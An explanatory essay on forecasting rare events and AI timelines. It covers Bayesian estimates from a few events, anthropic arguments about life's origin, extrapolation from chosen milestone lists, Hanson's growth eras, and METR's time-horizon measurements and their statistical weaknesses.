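In 2022 Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030, about seven and a half years later. They began with only the most recent one, in 2015, which gave 48%. Next they used the three most recent, in 2010, 2014 and 2015. To the nearest year, the gaps between them were four years and one year, followed by seven quiet years. Because the record starts with the 2010 earthquake, that one doesn't count, and the likelihood is

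λe^(−4λ) × λe^(−λ) × e^(−7λ) = λ²e^(−12λ)

After two earthquakes in 12 years, the chance of no earthquake in the next 7.5 years is (12 ÷ 19.5)², or 38%, under the scale-free prior with no virtual success. Laplace's rule, with each month as a trial, gives 24%. The forecasts differ because the scale-free prior gives much more weight to low rates, and two earthquakes are too little evidence to outweigh that difference.

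Adding the virtual success to the scale-free calculation changes the result to (12 ÷ 19.5)³, or 23%, almost the same as with Laplace's rule. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from this one imaginary earthquake, which makes a large difference when there are only two real ones. When Sevilla and Erdil extended the record back to 1906, to include fourteen earthquakes, the scale-free prior gave 44% and Laplace's rule, with yearly trials, gave 40%.

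### The origin of life

The best-studied inference from a single event is about how easily life begins. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and life left traces within the next billion years, perhaps much sooner. Many scientists have taken this early start as evidence that life begins easily on planets like Earth. In 2002 the astronomers Lineweaver and Davis concluded with 95% confidence that the probability of life beginning on such a planet was above 13%.

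The difficulty is that only a planet with life can have anyone on it to ask the question. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, allows for this by considering only histories in which life began before the present. He assumes that Earth became suitable for life 4.3 billion years ago and that life began 250 million years later. If life takes μ billion years to begin on average, the probability density for its beginning after t billion years is

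(1/μ) × e^(−t/μ) ÷ (1 − e^(−4.3/μ))

The denominator is the chance that life begins early enough for us to be here. When μ is much larger than 4.3, the density is almost flat, so life was about equally likely to begin at any time in the period. The probabilities for when life began on Earth are therefore nearly the same whether the average wait is 100 billion years or a trillion trillion years. An average wait of about 250 million years fits best, but the observed date is only about six times as probable with that wait as with an arbitrarily long one.

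With the scale-free prior, Brewer can't calculate a 95% interval, because the posterior weights on long waits add up to infinity. This happens for the same reason as with a record that begins with an event. Our existence guarantees that the record contains one origin of life, so that origin can't count as evidence against low rates. The only evidence left is its date, which hardly distinguishes one low rate from another.

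Brewer traces Lineweaver and Davis's confident result to their prior, which treated every probability of life from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior is less neutral than it may sound, because it gives the range from 0.49 to 0.51 as much weight as everything below 0.02. It almost excludes probabilities as low as one in a million before any evidence is considered.

*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) also takes account of how long evolution takes. Intelligent life appeared nearly four billion years after life began. If it always takes at least 3.5 billion years, a 4.5-billion-year-old planet can have intelligent life only if life began there within the first billion years. We would then find that life began early on Earth, however rare life is.

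They compare the probability of an early start if life begins very readily with the probability of an early start if life almost never begins. The ratio is roughly the time available for life to begin divided by the time it took. On their optimistic assumptions, life had 3 billion years to begin and did so within 200 million, so the ratio is 15. On their conservative assumptions, it had 900 million years and began within 800 million, so the ratio is 1.1 and the early start is almost no evidence that life begins readily.

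Even under the optimistic assumptions, the answer depends mostly on the prior. Spiegel and Turner try three priors, each covering rates from one origin per trillion years to 1,000 per billion years.

| What the prior treats as equally likely | Chance of a rate below one per billion years, before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Every order of magnitude | 50% | 12% |
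| Every average waiting time | 99.9% | Above 99% |

Spiegel and Turner prefer the middle prior, the scale-free one with limits at both ends. But nobody knows where the lower limit should be. If it were low enough to allow for only one origin of life in the observable universe, the 12% would become roughly 40%.

Discovering that life also began independently on Mars would change this, because our existence guarantees life on our own planet but not on a second one. Spiegel and Turner calculate that such a discovery would make very low rates far less likely under the scale-free prior.

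### Kipping's odds

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tries to find an answer that people with different priors would accept. Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve, whereas Kipping jointly estimates the rates at which life begins and intelligence evolves. He allows 5.3 billion years for both to happen, from the first oceans until the brightening Sun ends plant life about 900 million years from now.

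He then compares two extreme cases, one in which life begins almost immediately on a planet like the early Earth and one in which it almost never begins. The ratio between the probabilities of the evidence in these two cases is at least about

5.3 ÷ (2 × t)

where t is the time, in billions of years, from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. The ratio is lowest when intelligence evolves very slowly, so it is a minimum whatever the speed of evolution. Undisputed microfossils give a ratio of 2.8, and disputed traces of carbon from an earlier period give 8.7. The evidence on intelligence itself is weaker, with odds of about three to two that it would rarely evolve again.

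Within each extreme case, the probability of the evidence barely changes with the exact rate, so forecasters can agree on the ratio of 2.8 without agreeing on a prior over those rates. But they must still decide how likely each case was before seeing the evidence. Someone who starts at even odds ends at 2.8 to 1 in favour of a fast start, while someone who starts at 100 to 1 against ends at about 35 to 1 against. The comparison also leaves out the rates between the two extremes. When Kipping includes them and uses the scale-free prior, his results change with the lowest rate he allows, as Spiegel and Turner's did.

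The ratio also depends heavily on a single date. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, increases it to 13 by using a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. If that date is correct, the ratio passes the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. It would still not show that life is common, because planets like the early Earth may be rare. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, found that even earlier dates could only provide a lower limit on the rate, because an early start is compatible with any high rate. A survey of many other planets could also provide an upper limit.

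Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain why Brewer and Kipping used different formulas. Brewer's formula takes our presence at this time as given and uses only the date when life began as evidence. Kipping's also uses the time when we arrived within Earth's habitable period. Both are correct for the evidence they include. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman add a factor for the chance that any observers exist anywhere. With a million habitable planets, this factor would count against a probability of life much below one in a million per planet, but would barely distinguish between higher values. They conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out life being very rare. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, likewise find that the existence of life on Earth sets only a weak lower limit on how probable life was.

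*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reject the correction for our existence. They argue that life on Earth is old evidence, so we should judge its probability from the standpoint of a time before life began, when Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet that could represent all others like it. On this view, the evidence favours a rapid origin by more than 10 to 1. However, we are considering Earth rather than another planet because life began here. A winning lottery ticket is also ordinary before the draw, but a journalist who interviews only winners can't use them to estimate how many tickets win.

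### When people ask because something happened

Technological milestones do not usually need this correction. People would have been around to ask about computer chess whether or not Deep Blue had won in 1997, so its victory is ordinary evidence about how often such milestones occur. The exception is a technology that could kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record would find no such disaster in it, however likely one had been.

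A different selection effect does apply to milestones. People often ask how common something is because it has just happened. In December 2015 the River Lune in north-west England reached the highest flow ever measured on a British river. Before that, a standard analysis of its records implied that such a flood would occur less than once in 1,000 years. Adding the new flood to the same analysis changed the estimate to about once in 200 years.

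Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, use this case to study analyses done in response to a disaster. In a simple model where any flood above a fixed level triggers the analysis, they prove that estimates of flood levels are too high on average if the analyst includes the latest flood and too low if she leaves it out.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year. Many forecasters each wait until it happens, then estimate its yearly rate by dividing one by the number of years they waited. Their average estimate would be about 26%, more than twice the true rate. If they left out the event that prompted their estimate, they would have no events to count and would all estimate zero.

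Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the forecaster chose the stopping date in advance or stopped because an event occurred, since the likelihood is the same. If forecasters use the scale-free prior, start at a fixed date and always stop at the first event, or always at the third, exactly 95% of their 95% intervals still contain the true rate. The mean rate can mislead them, but the interval is wide enough to allow for when they ask the question.

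This guarantee fails if a forecaster watches many possible events and then asks about whichever one happened. Suppose there are 100 possible breakthroughs, each with an average wait of 1,000 years. One of them will typically happen within about ten years. If the forecaster looks only at that breakthrough, she sees one event in ten years and calculates a 95% interval from one every 395 years to one every 2.7 years. The true rate, one every 1,000 years, is well outside that interval. Someone who asks how often AI makes a particular kind of breakthrough because one was in the news this week may be making this mistake.

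Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, describes a related problem in checking old predictions, which is that at any given time we can see the events that came early but not the ones that will come late. Lehmann examined 2,018 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that already had answers in August 2024. Of these, 35 had deadlines still in the future and had answers only because the event had already happened. Including those 35, fewer than 2% of the questions, made events appear about 1.5 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts.

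Lehmann names technological milestones among the events that cause this bias. If someone in 2026 checks old predictions about AI against only the milestones reached so far, AI will seem to be ahead of schedule even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. That person can avoid this by using only predictions whose deadlines have passed, whether or not AI has reached the milestones.

### What a few events establish

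A single occurrence proves that an event is possible. With Davidson's preferred inputs, decades without AGI barely raised the probability that it is impossible, but one success would reduce that probability to zero. Deep Blue's 1997 victory proved that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but it did not prove that AGI is possible.

A few occurrences also make extreme rates unlikely, whatever prior the forecaster prefers, as long as she gives other rates some weight. If an event happens once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in a given 20 years is 2%, and the chance of seeing it three or more times is about one in 760,000. If it happens once a year on average, the chance of seeing it no more than three times in 20 years is about one in 310,000. These figures assume that the rate is constant and that she chose the event and the period before knowing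 what would happen. She cannot tell from three events whether the rate is constant, and they are compatible with an average gap of three years or of thirty.

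## Extrapolating from a chosen list of milestones

A forecaster cannot tell from three events whether the rate is constant, but many writers on technology assume it is rising. They list milestones, notice that the gaps between them are getting shorter, and extend the pattern into the future. Their forecasts depend on which milestones they list, how they date them, and which curve they fit to the gaps.

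### Three landmarks and an end date

Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo won at Go in 2016. In 2025 AI models first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The gaps between these milestones are 19 and 9 years. The calculation that follows is only an illustration, and its dates are not serious forecasts.

Suppose every gap is 9/19, or about 47%, as long as the one before. The next gap is then 4.3 years, so the next landmark comes in 2029. Later gaps last 2.0 years, 1.0 years and so on, shrinking so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 8.1 years. The series therefore ends in 2033. In general, if a gap of b years follows a longer gap of a years,

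next gap = b² ÷ a

time until the series ends = b² ÷ (a − b)

The tenth landmark after the Olympiad would come less than two days after the ninth. No field of research can produce landmarks that quickly, so the pattern must break down before the end date. Some writers nevertheless treat such a date as the moment when technology transforms the world.

The table shows what happens if the forecaster keeps the first and last landmarks but changes the middle one.

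| Middle landmark | Gaps in years | Next landmark | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo wins at Go (2016) | 19, 9 | 2029 | 2033 |
| A deep neural network wins the ImageNet contest (2012) | 15, 13 | 2036 | About 2110 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 14, 14 | 2039 | Never |
| A driverless car finishes a 132-mile desert race (2005) | 8, 20 | 2075 | Never |

A reasonable person could choose any of these four. When the driverless car is included, AI progress seems to be slowing down. The method also gives a date for the next landmark without identifying what that landmark will be, so nothing in the calculation connects 2029 or 2036 with AGI.

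Small changes to the milestones' dates matter too. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, five months before it played Lee Sedol. If the forecaster uses 2015, the series ends in 2037 instead of 2033. The Olympiad date depends on the standard she sets. The 2025 models all failed the sixth problem, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes, so she would need a later date if she required a perfect score. If a silver medal were enough, she could use 2024, and the series would end in 2029.

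The constant ratio is also an assumption, and two gaps are too few to test it, because some constant ratio fits any two gaps exactly. Gaps of 19 and 9 years also fit a constant decrease of 10 years, which would make the next gap −1 years. The landmarks may not be accelerating at all. If they arrive randomly at a constant average rate, the chance that the second gap is at most r times as long as the first is r ÷ (1 + r). For r = 9/19 that is 9/28, or 32%, so gaps like these would not be unusual without any acceleration. Half the time, the second gap would be shorter than the first, and the method would produce an end date.

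### From the big bang to the internet

A longer list should make the trend clearer if the list is sound. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2002) collected thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe. He had first drawn up a list with colleagues, and critics had suspected bias. His new sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They contained 302 dates, which he grouped into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the internet.

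Modis wanted to measure how the complexity of the world had grown. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore inversely proportional to the time until the next. He had no separate measurement of complexity, so his rising curve of complexity only restates the shrinking gaps between milestones.

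Modis fitted two curves to this record. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 47% as long as the one before, which happens to match the chess, Go and Olympiad example. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years. Counting from 1995, the date he later gave for the internet milestone, the series would have ended in 2020. The other curve was a logistic, or S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. On that curve, the next gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years.

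The logistic curve fitted somewhat better than the exponential, but the data ruled out neither. Deviations as large as those Modis found would occur about 30% of the time if the exponential were correct, compared with 70% if the logistic were. He also rejected the exponential because it implied that people alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that can ever happen. But the logistic led him to a strange conclusion too, that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, because the curve is symmetrical and peaks around 1990.

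A forecast depends most on the recent end of the list, where Modis had the least data. Of the thirteen lists, only Sagan's and his own dealt with the twentieth century. Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second lasts about 475 years. His last eleven entries are about 480 years apart on average, because he described roughly one development for each second. Modis recognised this distortion, and his last three milestones come from his own list:

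- modern physics, the car and the aeroplane, around 1900
- nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA, around 1950
- the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, around 1995

These gaps are 50 and 45 years. The two-gap formula would put the next milestone in 2035 and the end of the series in 2400. If Modis had counted the transistor (1947) and the structure of DNA (1953) separately, one of the gaps would have been six years.

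The inventor Ray Kurzweil used these lists in a 2005 book about the singularity, his name for a coming period of change so rapid that it is hard to see past. He plotted the time between events against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic, and found a roughly straight line from the first life to the computer. He argued that this acceleration did not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists showed it.

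Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that he had failed to make the lists independent. He had chosen the events on one list and supplied the dates on another, and the remaining twelve had influenced both. One of the twelve was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

### Why recent events crowd together

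People know more about recent events and tend to find them more important. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that this tendency is enough to produce all of the acceleration in Modis's data, because people who list milestones look back from the present.

Someone could pick one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap between events would be 90% of the age of the earlier event, so every gap would be a tenth as long as the last. On a plot like Kurzweil's, the gaps would form a perfectly straight line, whatever happened in history. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found change accelerating towards 1500.

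The same blogger had earlier proposed another explanation for the last two thousand years, in which every billion people make a constant two breakthroughs per century. On that view, history accelerates because the population grows. The forecast for AGI similarly changed when progress was measured against the number of researchers instead of years.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) had already asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. Lanier made similar lists that led to other conclusions. One list, of Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, suggested that space exploration was winding down. Another, of American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and the movements of the 1960s, suggested that moral progress would reach a singularity in about 1969.

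Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered Lanier that his trends become clearer as he adds more points. He asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating machine from 1901 that offered more computation for the money than one from 2001. This is a good defence of his charts of computing costs, because anyone can measure a machine's speed and price. It doesn't defend his charts of historical milestones, because no measurement determines whether the invention of writing belongs on the same list as the first flowering plants. The agreement among his fifteen lists adds little support, because every list-maker was looking back from the present.

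Kurzweil himself does not think the milestone chart can be used to date anything. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended its line into the future, and the writer Kevin Kelly used the result to argue that a singularity would always seem near. Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He wrote that a forecaster can extend a straight line only if the time axis has a linear scale and after checking that some technology exists to continue the trend. In his view, the milestone charts show only that acceleration has occurred. He bases his own date for the singularity, 2045, mainly on the growth of computing power.

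Others have nevertheless used his events to derive a date. Korotayev (2018) found in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that the events fit a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite time, in this case around 2029.

Modis later checked his two curves in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI and other fields. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, on a new list of fourteen since the domestication of fire, and forecasts the next for 2050–2052. AI therefore came too late for the exponential curve and too early for the logistic one. Even this test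 depends on his judgement, because someone who counted the smartphone as a milestone could say that the exponential curve's first date was right.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives strong evidence against the exponential, which implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. But a forecaster who fits an S-curve still has to guess where it will level off. The same chapter put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the European Union. More than 90% of people in both places now use the internet.

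### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson avoids choosing landmarks by fitting curves to the size of the world economy. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Most come from the economist Brad De Long, who inferred early output from population by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson has only two population estimates: about ten thousand people around two million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

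A hyperbola fits these data badly, with an average error of 10%, and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson gets an average error of 1.7% by assuming three eras, each with its own constant growth rate, and allowing sudden or gradual changes between them.

| Era | Time for output to double | When it becomes dominant | Doublings of output it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
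| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the economy was then in the middle of a slow transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

The economy grew about 250 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and about 140 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. If another era follows with a similar jump in growth rate, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. To estimate when that era might begin, Hanson assumes that the industrial era will last for about as many doublings of the economy as an earlier era did. This gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. If he instead counts the doublings of each era's own sector while it is dominant, he gets 2067 or 2075. If he also treats the growth of animal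 brains before humans as an era, he gets 2072 or 2120, depending on how he counts doublings.

Hanson's projections are conditional on taking the sequence of eras seriously, and he accepts that the economy may be near limits that rule out a faster era. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, compared with actual growth of 37-fold, and it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. A version with four eras did much better, predicting 35-fold growth, but its dates for the next era range from 1963 to 2162. He concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than those of growth rates. In the abstract of the final version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

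Growth since 2000 provides another test of the three-era model. In the model, the old and new parts of the economy are equal by 2020, so growth should then be halfway between their two rates, at 5.7% a year (a doubling every 12.5 years). The world economy has instead been growing by around 3% a year. Hanson's preferred model was therefore wrong about the current era, which is a reason to doubt its forecast for the next one. That forecast also relies on just two jumps between economic eras, with the growth of brains as a doubtful third.

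Other researchers have kept the hyperbola. In the best-known example, a 1960 article, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion, and Hanson cites the article as an infamous warning against taking a model too literally. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) moved the date to 2052, give or take ten years. Such dates depend heavily on which period of history the researcher uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that extrapolating growth from the years 500 to 1000 gives infinite output around 2100, while extrapolating growth from 1300 to 1950 gives a date in the late twentieth century.

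### What fraction of the way?

A list of past milestones doesn't show how much further AI has to go. To estimate this, Hanson began an informal poll in 2012, described in *AI Progress Estimate*, of people who had worked in a branch of AI for about twenty years. He asked how far the branch had moved toward human-level abilities in those twenty years, as a fraction of the distance it had to cover at the start. To avoid counting only successes, he asked about each branch as researchers had defined it at the start of the period.

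| Branch of AI | Researcher | Share covered in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% |
| Representing knowledge | Murray Shanahan | 10% |
| Language | Claire Cardie | 20% |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 10% |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Less than 1% |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level |

Hanson himself estimated that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He concluded that, at the current rate of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries".

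AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same calculation to about fifteen answers that Hanson collected and 107 from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Hanson's answers imply that the typical branch will reach human level 372 years after 2020, while the 2016 answers imply 36. Experience explains part of the difference. In the 2016 survey, answers from researchers with less than ten years in their branch implied 24 years, while answers from those with at least twenty implied 142, though there were only eight of them. The more experienced researchers may have been more realistic, or their averages may have included slow decades that newcomers never saw. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating.

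If progress accelerates, dividing twenty years by the share covered overestimates the time needed. If a field has covered 5% of the distance and the distance covered doubles every five years, it will cover the rest in about 22 years rather than 380. Critics of Hanson's forecast have pointed out that the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before his poll. Continuing at "current rates" for nearly four centuries would mean repeating that increase about eighteen times, which is physically impossible with ordinary computers. If progress in those twenty years depended on the growth in computing power, researchers must either reach human level much sooner than he calculated or slow down for lack of computing power.

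Fourteen years after the first answers, the forecast looks badly wrong for language. At Cardie's rate, AI would have covered about a third of the distance by now and would reach human level in 2093. Today's models already write, translate and answer questions as well as most people. Mitchell's field has also advanced much further than you would expect from her 5% estimate. In an informal trial in the early 2020s, a language model solved nine out of ten letter-string analogies of the kind she had studied. The low figures for robotics have held up better, because robots are still far clumsier than people at most manual work. Hanson could also argue that human-level AI requires human-level ability in most branches, not just a few. But the rate measured from 1992 to 2012 poorly predicted even the next decade of progress in the branches that mattered most.

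In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that the deep learning boom looked no different from earlier AI booms. He also thought that if progress is not especially lumpy and we don't know how close we are, AI is more likely to be halfway to human level than five years away. This is reasonable for someone without measurements of progress, but it is not a reason to ignore measurements once they exist.

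### Milestones with a common cause

AI milestones often have the same causes, though the simplest calculations treat them as independent. A deep neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and AlphaGo combined networks of the same general kind with trial-and-error learning. Companies used both ideas, with far more computing power, to build the models that reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard. Ilya Sutskever co-authored the papers on the ImageNet network and AlphaGo, and he co-founded OpenAI, one of the companies behind the Olympiad results. Deep Blue, by contrast, relied on custom chess chips and rules that experts had tuned by hand. So in the first example, the approach to AI changed during the 19-year gap between Deep Blue and AlphaGo, but not during the 9-year gap between AlphaGo and the Olympiad results.

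Funding also links the milestones. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after deep learning had shown its value, and so paid for the computers that trained AlphaGo. Success attracts investment, which makes the next success more likely, and a loss of confidence can delay progress in every branch of AI at once. Companies also tend to attempt public challenges that look achievable, so the date of a milestone partly reflects when a company decided to pay for the attempt.

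A list of related milestones contains less evidence than its length suggests. If six milestones in 20 years all resulted from two breakthroughs, the forecaster has seen only two independent events. If she treats the milestones as six independent events, the upper end of her 95% interval for the rate will be about five times the lower end, when it should be 23 times.

A shared cause can also make the gaps between milestones shrink without any lasting acceleration. Suppose researchers discover a powerful new method every 20 years. They solve one famous problem with it immediately and others after four, six and seven years, as they learn to use it and funding grows. Someone extrapolating from these gaps of four, two and one years would expect the next milestone six months later and the gaps to shrink to zero by year eight. The next milestone would instead arrive in year 20, with the next method.

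The same dependence can make progress faster than a forecaster expects. If one method and growing computing power produced several recent milestones, they may soon produce others in fields where AI has achieved little. Davidson's model gave only a 0.8% chance of three remaining achievements by 2036 because it treated them as independent. If a single advance could deliver all three, the chance would be close to the 20% he gave each one.

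## Forecasts from measured capability trends

A forecaster who knows only when Deep Blue beat Kasparov can't tell how close chess programs were to beating him in 1990. But the programs also played rated games, and their ratings climbed towards the champion's for decades. With a series of measurements like this, and a score that represents the capability being forecast, a forecaster can estimate the time left by dividing the remaining gap by the rate of improvement.

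### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures this. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. Each model then attempts every task six times.

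METR next fits a curve for each model. If p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, then

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. Suppose β is 0.6 and the horizon is eight hours. The model then has a 65% chance on a four-hour task and a 35% chance on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only 1.6 hours, and its 99% horizon is under three minutes.

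The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on individual tasks varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

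### From seven months to four

METR reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates show faster growth in recent years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates a doubling time of roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With a larger set of tasks introduced in January 2026, METR estimated about 131 days for the period since 2023.

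Two values are enough for a rough check. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about twelve hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

By then the test was nearly too easy for the models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. On 8 May 2026 METR made the last addition to the original series, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

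METR resumed its measurements in November with longer, more open-ended tasks, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The new tasks extend the trend, but a forecaster who joins the two series has to assume that an hour of difficulty means the same in both.

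Whether a single exponential fits the trend depends on the period. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models, meaning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

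According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, a doubling time of 3.5 months would imply that either AI can reach the top of these benchmarks without being AGI, the pace will drop sharply in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. By November 2026 the pace had not dropped.

### How many independent points the trend has

The public data cover 26 AI systems but provide fewer than 26 independent pieces of evidence, because many of the systems are successive versions from the same few companies, those companies adopt one another's methods, and reasoning training raised the scores of several systems at about the same time. The data establish the recent pace of progress quite well, because the systems' results are consistent with one another. They provide far less evidence about how long a given pace lasts, since it has clearly changed only once. Applying Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant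 rule to one change in seven years gives a 32% chance of another within 18 months.

METR's 228 tasks also overlap, because they belong to 79 families of similar problems. In Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by the same system at the same task were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Running a model six times on a task therefore yields much less than six times the information.

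Very few of the tasks were difficult. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and pointed out that solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do. A company could therefore raise a model's horizon without improving the model as much at other work.

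The figures for how long tasks take people are another source of error. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

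The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change how fast they grow. But the doubling time would be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

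### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all 26 systems. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, which means that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

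Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and moves some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The new curve predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight line did, on all twelve scores Nguyen and Fithian calculated.

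Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of AI ability on software tasks, but with misleading minute labels on part of its vertical axis.

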